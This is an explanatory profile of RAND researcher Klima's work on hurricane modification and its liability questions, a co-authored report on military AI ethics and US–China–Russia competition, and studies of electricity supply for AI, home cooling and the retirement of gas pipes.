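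Klima was surprised to find that people who recognised the uncertainty in hurricane forecasts were angrier at scientists. She had expected them to be more forgiving, because earlier research on car accidents suggested that people blame others less when they think chance played a part. The correlation between recognising uncertainty and anger was 0.27, which is modest and accounts for only about 7% of the variation in anger. It was still 0.21 after she controlled for age, education, income, hurricane experience and doubts about whether modification works.

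Klima offered several explanations. People who know that forecasts are uncertain may think it reckless to interfere with something so large and unpredictable. Or people who already dislike modification may become more doubtful about forecasts as a result. Strong beliefs about protecting nature could also produce both attitudes. She proposed an experiment that would give a random half of participants detailed information about uncertainty before asking how they felt.

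Her measure of uncertainty may be part of the problem. It averaged agreement with five statements. Anger was most closely related (0.30) to the statement that forecasts are imperfect because scientists don't completely understand hurricanes, and had almost no relation (0.01) to the statement that the cone on a forecast map shows how uncertain the forecast is. Klima may have partly measured distrust of scientists, which would naturally go with anger at them.

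The sample was not random. About 55% of respondents had a college degree, compared with 26% of Floridians, two-thirds were women, and their incomes were higher than in the state as a whole. Klima thought such people might know more than most about hurricane modification, but the respondents still knew little about it.

### Liability and compensation

Anger could lead to lawsuits. Courts generally treat a hurricane as an "act of God", a natural event for which no person is responsible. Klima and colleagues warned that a modified storm might no longer qualify, which would expose whoever changed it to claims at home and abroad. Those claims might go beyond wind and flood damage, because hurricanes carry heat and moisture over long distances and farmers who lost their usual rain could have a grievance too. *In the future, we could snuff out cyclones*, from the ANU Institute for Climate, Energy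 and Disaster Solutions, describes a similar dispute in Asia, where India and other neighbours of China feared that a Chinese plan to redirect atmospheric moisture would take water from their rivers.

The government might be able to claim sovereign immunity, the doctrine that people cannot sue a state without its consent. Klima and colleagues thought this defence might apply if courts compared hurricane modification to earthquakes, floods and fires, but said the law was largely unexplored. CEDM had assigned the legal question to collaborators at Vermont Law School.

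Proving a claim would also be difficult. In the 2011 study, natural variation changed a storm's winds more than the pumps did, so a storm could strengthen even if the pumps had worked. A homeowner would have to show what the hurricane would have done without the intervention, and the government would find it just as hard to show that the intervention was harmless. Huang and colleagues propose comparing large sets of simulations with and without steering. That could give a court a probability that the steering caused the damage, but nobody could determine from the simulations exactly what the storm would have done otherwise.

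Huang and colleagues also point to the UN's Environmental Modification Convention as a precedent for international rules. The convention bans military and other hostile uses of environmental modification techniques, so it would do little to help a country damaged by a well-meant attempt to protect Florida.

The legal scholars Joan Vogel of Vermont Law School and John Echeverria of Georgetown suggested to Klima that the government could prevent lawsuits with a Hurricane Modification Program that paid extra compensation to people affected by a modified storm. Klima thought a programme to interfere with something so unpredictable could frighten residents however much it paid, and that causing deaths is politically unattractive even if more people would have died otherwise. Governments accept a similar trade-off with vaccination, but Klima was unsure whether the same argument would work for hurricanes.

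Compensation would not settle who should pay for the programme. Klima and colleagues found that the pumps prevented the most damage in areas with very expensive property, including multimillion-dollar houses. Inland taxpayers would be subsidising coastal residents, and the team expected this to cause resentment, especially since the government could make the decision alone. Shutters and stronger roofs let owners decide how much risk to take, although some will do nothing.

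Measuring losses in dollars makes the unfairness worse. Klima and colleagues noted that straps for anchoring manufactured homes are cheap and cost-effective, yet hardly reduce total losses because the homes are worth so little. Applied to steering, the same calculation would favour sending storms toward poor places. One of Klima's interviewees would accept steering storms away from large population centres, calling it "not fair to those who live there, but better overall."

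### Single storms and geoengineering

Geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, raises some of the same questions over a much larger area and a longer time. Mark Lawrence, a climate scientist who praised Klima's hurricane papers to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, classed changing a single hurricane as weather modification rather than geoengineering. A government steering one storm would act within days and put people at risk along a few possible tracks. Reflecting sunlight for years would change the odds of storms around the world, and no victim could attribute a particular hurricane to it.

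Seasonal cooling falls between the two. Tom Ackerman of the University of Washington told the same forum about a scheme to shade the Gulf of Mexico from early summer through autumn, which would require a decision long before any storm appeared. Klima's seasonal pumps would also run whether or not a hurricane came, but over a much smaller area.

RAND has studied the governance of geoengineering, but Klima was not an author of that work. In *Climate Control* (2021), Grisé, Yonekura and colleagues reviewed the geopolitical risks of geoengineering and the international legal mechanisms that might manage them. In RAND's *Manipulating the Climate*, Yonekura warned that countries might feel pressure to use such technologies if they failed to cut emissions. Klima's known publications on deliberately changing the weather all concern hurricanes, and none deals with geoengineering itself.

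## Work at RAND on military AI, energy and other technologies

At RAND, Klima was one of seven people who studied the ethics of military AI for the US Air Force. Military AI differs from hurricane risk because a rival country can respond to a new weapon by building its own. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) asked whether the United States would be at a disadvantage if it limited its use of AI in war and China and Russia did not.

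The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources commissioned the study from Project AIR FORCE, an Air Force-funded research centre within RAND. The team worked from October 2017 to September 2018 and delivered its report in October 2018, but it became public only in 2020. The preface warns that the report was out of date by then.

Klima is sixth of the report's seven authors. The lead author, Forrest Morgan, is not the M. Granger Morgan who supervised her doctorate. The front matter does not list who wrote which part, so the report's views belong to all seven jointly. The team interviewed 29 experts and used the results to write a public survey, much as Klima had done in her study of hurricane modification. That approach might reflect her influence, but many other researchers also interview experts before writing a survey.

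### Ethical, operational and strategic risks

Military AI includes software that sorts drone footage, recommends targets to a commander or recognises faces at a checkpoint. The most controversial systems are autonomous weapons, which can find and destroy targets without a human operator taking part in the decision. Morgan and colleagues considered systems that might be in use within 10–15 years and left out the more distant possibility of a superintelligent machine turning on humanity.

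They sorted the risks into ethical, operational and strategic ones. The ethical risks include breaches of the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians, and invasions of privacy by systems that analyse large amounts of personal data. Another is that there may be no one to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. Klima had found a similar gap in responsibility for modified storms. Some critics also think that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, even if it picks the right target.

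Operational risks are about whether a system does what its commander intends. The system may be unreliable, an enemy may hack it or corrupt the data it learns from, or it may behave in ways that nobody predicted. Strategic risks include leaders taking greater risks because they expect fewer casualties when machines replace soldiers. An autonomous weapon might also escalate a conflict through where it attacks or how much force it uses, and the technology could spread to terrorists.

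In structured interviews, the 24 experts named speed, accuracy and precision as likely benefits of military AI, but they feared that the systems would decide too quickly or be worse than people at telling fighters from civilians. A system could do well in tests and still do badly in the confusion of a real war. The experts also worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when it makes no sense. Having a human approve every strike offers little protection if this bias leads them to approve whatever the machine suggests.

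The team ranked the risks by how often the experts mentioned them. This measures how widely the experts shared a concern, not how likely the risk is or how much harm it would do. A decision analyst would want to know those too, because an unlikely failure that could start a war matters more than a common one that wastes a missile.

### How China and Russia differ from the United States

Morgan and colleagues thought the United States would not have the head start in military AI that it had with atomic weapons and stealth aircraft. China was developing robots and systems that combine data from many sensors to find hidden targets. Russia also had an advanced robotics programme, but was putting more effort into defensive systems, planning tools, electronic and cyber warfare, and disinformation. It was already using AI in its operations abroad.

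American military planners also faced objections from their suppliers. More than 4,000 Google employees reportedly signed a letter against building "warfare technology", and Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to detect objects in drone footage. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so the objections went well beyond "killer robots". The team didn't know whether employees of Chinese companies would raise similar concerns.

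China had proposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia opposed it. But China defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not have constrained its own programme. The team therefore doubted that China's stated concerns about human dignity were sincere.

Morgan and colleagues were more confident that China and Russia cared about operational and strategic risks. No government wants weapons that an enemy can hack, or software that gives its generals reckless advice in a crisis. The team suggested that governments that insist on central control might worry about these risks even more than others. Their case for cooperation with both countries depends on this inference from self-interest, which doesn't require trusting anyone's good intentions.

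The Air Force had also asked whether any of the three countries had ethical or cultural limits that an opponent could exploit. The team found no specific weakness of that kind.

### What Americans said they would accept

About 2,500 people in the United States took the survey, which had 26 questions plus nine about the respondents themselves. They took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they were not a random sample of the public.

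Many of the statements came in pairs that differed in one detail. In one pair, a missile searches for and destroys targets either with or without human authorisation. In another, a robot at a checkpoint identifies enemy fighters and either reports or subdues them. In a third, a fighter jet takes control when its pilot loses concentration, then either flies home or destroys the remaining targets. The team could compare the answers within a pair to see how much that one detail mattered.

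Respondents generally supported continued investment in military AI, but were concerned about accountability and human dignity, and thought a human should have to authorise any attack that takes a life. They were more willing to allow autonomous weapons if US forces were losing a battle, especially if the enemy was already using them.

Morgan and colleagues concluded that the public understands the need to match an enemy's escalation, which goes a little further than their questions did. They advised that US forces should be able to match an enemy as soon as it starts using fully autonomous weapons, but they had asked respondents about a battle that the enemy was winning. Someone might accept such weapons to avoid a defeat and still not want the military to use them in a battle it could win without them.

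### Keeping pace and the case for a ban

The team recommended that the Air Force prepare to fight and win in a world where military AI is common. It should develop the technology where a cost-benefit analysis favours it, which would mostly be for nonlethal uses such as processing intelligence. For lethal weapons, a human should normally approve each use of force. Some systems would also need to act on their own under supervision, or with full autonomy if the situation demanded it, but an operator should always be able to step in.

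Those last two requirements are hard to meet together. A commander has the most reason to allow full autonomy when events are moving too fast for a person, which is also when an operator is least likely to intervene in time.

Alongside this build-up, Morgan and colleagues wanted the United States to explore confidence-building measures with China and Russia, such as sharing information, to make misunderstanding or accidental conflict less likely. American officials would first identify shared interests, then raise them at the United Nations or in direct talks. The team also recommended closer cooperation with allies and more effort to explain the military's safeguards to the public.

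Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can object that this policy would help cause the arms race it prepares for. Nearly 4,000 researchers signed a 2015 open letter warning of such a race and of lethal AI reaching terrorists or dictators. If the United States builds fully autonomous weapons in case China uses them, China has the same reason to build its own. Both countries could keep a promise never to use them first and still end up with large stocks, which others could steal or copy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, therefore wanted a treaty banning the development and production of the weapons as well as their use.

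Morgan and colleagues warned that competition could lead countries to rush weapons into service before they were safe. But they thought that refusing to compete would leave the technology to other countries. They did not expect a treaty soon because most of the major military powers opposed one. The campaign counted 26 countries in favour of a ban. At a UN meeting in August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile pushed for treaty negotiations, while the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed any new legal instrument.

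The weak point in the team's argument is that the United States was one of the countries whose opposition made a ban unlikely. An Air Force general has to plan around that opposition, but a president could change it. It makes sense for a report written for the Air Force to treat the prospects for a treaty as given, but the report is much less useful as an argument that the United States should oppose one.

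A ban would be hard to verify, though, because the same missile might be able to run with or without human authorisation, depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which by looking at it. Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on because they don't require a country to give anything up, but for the same reason they would do less to stop a race.

The US military continued to invest in AI. The science magazine Undark reported that the Defense Department had requested $1.8 billion for AI and machine learning in 2024, and another $1.4 billion for an initiative that would use AI to link vehicles, sensors and people. The RAND team had recommended this direction, but the military had chosen it before the study began, so the spending is weak evidence of the report's influence.

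The report touches on cyber security in its discussion of hacking and in a survey question about whether the military may exploit flaws in commercial software instead of telling the manufacturer. But a jointly written report on military AI is weak evidence that Klima moved into cyber security or defence. Her XPRIZE biography mentions neither subject and describes her as a specialist in decision analysis on energy and the environment, with a professional certificate in cost estimating. Her other recent RAND work fits that description.

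### Cooling rented homes in Los Angeles

In 2024 Los Angeles County began drafting a rule that would set a maximum indoor temperature for rented homes. The rule would cover only the parts of the county outside its cities, but Park and colleagues, with Klima as second author, studied what would happen if every city in the county adopted it too.

The obvious way for a landlord to comply with the rule is to install air conditioning, but this could add to the strain on the grid when tenants need it most, and a power cut would leave everyone without cooling. Air conditioners already make up 60–70% of the county's peak household electricity demand in summer, according to RAND (2025), and an even larger share on the hottest days. Southern California Edison, an electricity company, has found that many of its transformers and other equipment could fail in the heat waves it expects by 2030.

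The team used EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's model of energy use in buildings, to compare ways of keeping homes cool. They ran more than 1,000 simulations with different cooling methods, temperature limits and weather, and calculated the indoor temperature and electricity use in each, according to RAND's *Los Angeles Is Getting Hotter* (2025). Both results matter because two methods might keep a room equally cool but put very different loads on the grid. The study also relates to another subject in Klima's biography, the resilience of California's electricity system to natural hazards.

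### Electricity for AI

Klima also co-wrote, with six others, a RAND report on how much power the United States could add for AI, *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (van Soest, Park and colleagues, 2025). The report examines supply, which is hard to estimate because developers never finish many of the power plants they propose, and some finished plants can't be relied on when demand is highest. A solar farm, for example, produces nothing on a winter evening.

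In simplified form, an estimate of this kind works as follows:

added capacity = sum of (planned capacity × chance of completion × share available at peak demand) − retirements

Suppose that a solar farm and a battery plant are each meant to supply 1,000 megawatts and each have a 40% chance of completion. If the grid operator can count on 30% of the solar farm's capacity at peak demand and 80% of the battery plant's, the solar farm adds 120 megawatts to the estimate and the battery plant adds 320. (These numbers are invented.)

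TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) gives RAND's estimates without naming the study, which is probably this one:

| Type of supply | Planned by 2030 (gigawatts) | Net addition (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to the grid | 151 | 33 |
| On customers' own sites | 149 | 49 |
| Total | 300 | 82 |

About 27% of the planned capacity remains after the adjustments. Not all of the 82 gigawatts would be available to AI, because homes, factories and electric cars also need power.

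There are large regional differences within the national total. RAND found that most of the planned grid-connected capacity was in the area run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Elsewhere, retirements could cancel out most of the new capacity or exceed it. A new gas plant in Texas would do little to supply a data centre in Virginia. RAND also assumed that data centres always need their full supply. If they could postpone some of their work when the grid was under strain, the same capacity would serve more of them.

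RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) lists ways to get more from the existing grid:

| Measure | Extra capacity by 2030 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Give priority to batteries, gas and other dependable sources | up to 64 |
| Finish projects that are already well advanced | up to 63 |
| Add batteries to all solar and wind projects | up to 30 |
| Raise completion rates by 5 percentage points | 26 |
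| Delay half of the planned gas and coal retirements | 22 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. A nearly finished battery project, for example, could count towards the first, second and fourth. Delaying the retirement of old coal and gas plants is one of the quicker options, but it prolongs their air pollution, and RAND advised planners to consider the health effects.

RAND continued the series in 2026 with reports including *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites*, which assessed 22 places, including 17 Department of Energy sites. The three best-placed sites were two in Texas, Stargate and Pantex, and one in Missouri, the Kansas City National Security Campus.

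RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could add another 92–297 gigawatts by 2030. The largest dependable gain, 65–130 gigawatts, would come from making it faster and cheaper to connect power plants to the grid. Faster permits would add 16–54 gigawatts, better use of transmission lines would add up to about 7, and backup generators and other supplementary sources would add 11–106.

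The low end of the overall range is the sum of the four low estimates, and the high end is the sum of the four high ones. Adding the estimates doesn't account for RAND's point that the reforms depend on one another, since a quick permit is of little use to a plant that then waits years for a connection. All four reforms are also unlikely to reach the top of their ranges together, so 297 gigawatts is best read as a ceiling.

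### Retiring gas pipes in Southern California

Klima's role is clearest in a report for the California Energy Commission, *How to Select Strategic Pilot Sites to Decommission Portions of Gas Infrastructure*, which lists Klima and Kalra as the primary authors on its title page. Klima, Kalra and colleagues (2026) studied where Southern California might first shut down parts of its gas network and switch the buildings there to electricity.

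A gas company has to maintain a pipe even if only a few homes still use it. Converting scattered homes to electricity therefore saves little on maintenance, but converting every home on one section of pipe allows the company to close that section. The team built a decision support tool and held public workshops to help choose which sections to convert.

They found that the cheapest sites were not necessarily the ones communities would choose first. Considering other priorities would probably make the pilot projects more expensive. Klima had encountered a similar problem in her hurricane work, where counting only dollars undervalued the straps for manufactured homes.

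Residents might also pay more each month. According to the California Energy Commission, electricity was expensive enough compared with gas at the time of the study that switching would raise total utility bills at the chosen sites unless the projects offset the increase, for example with solar panels. The reduction in greenhouse gas emissions depends on how California generates the extra electricity.
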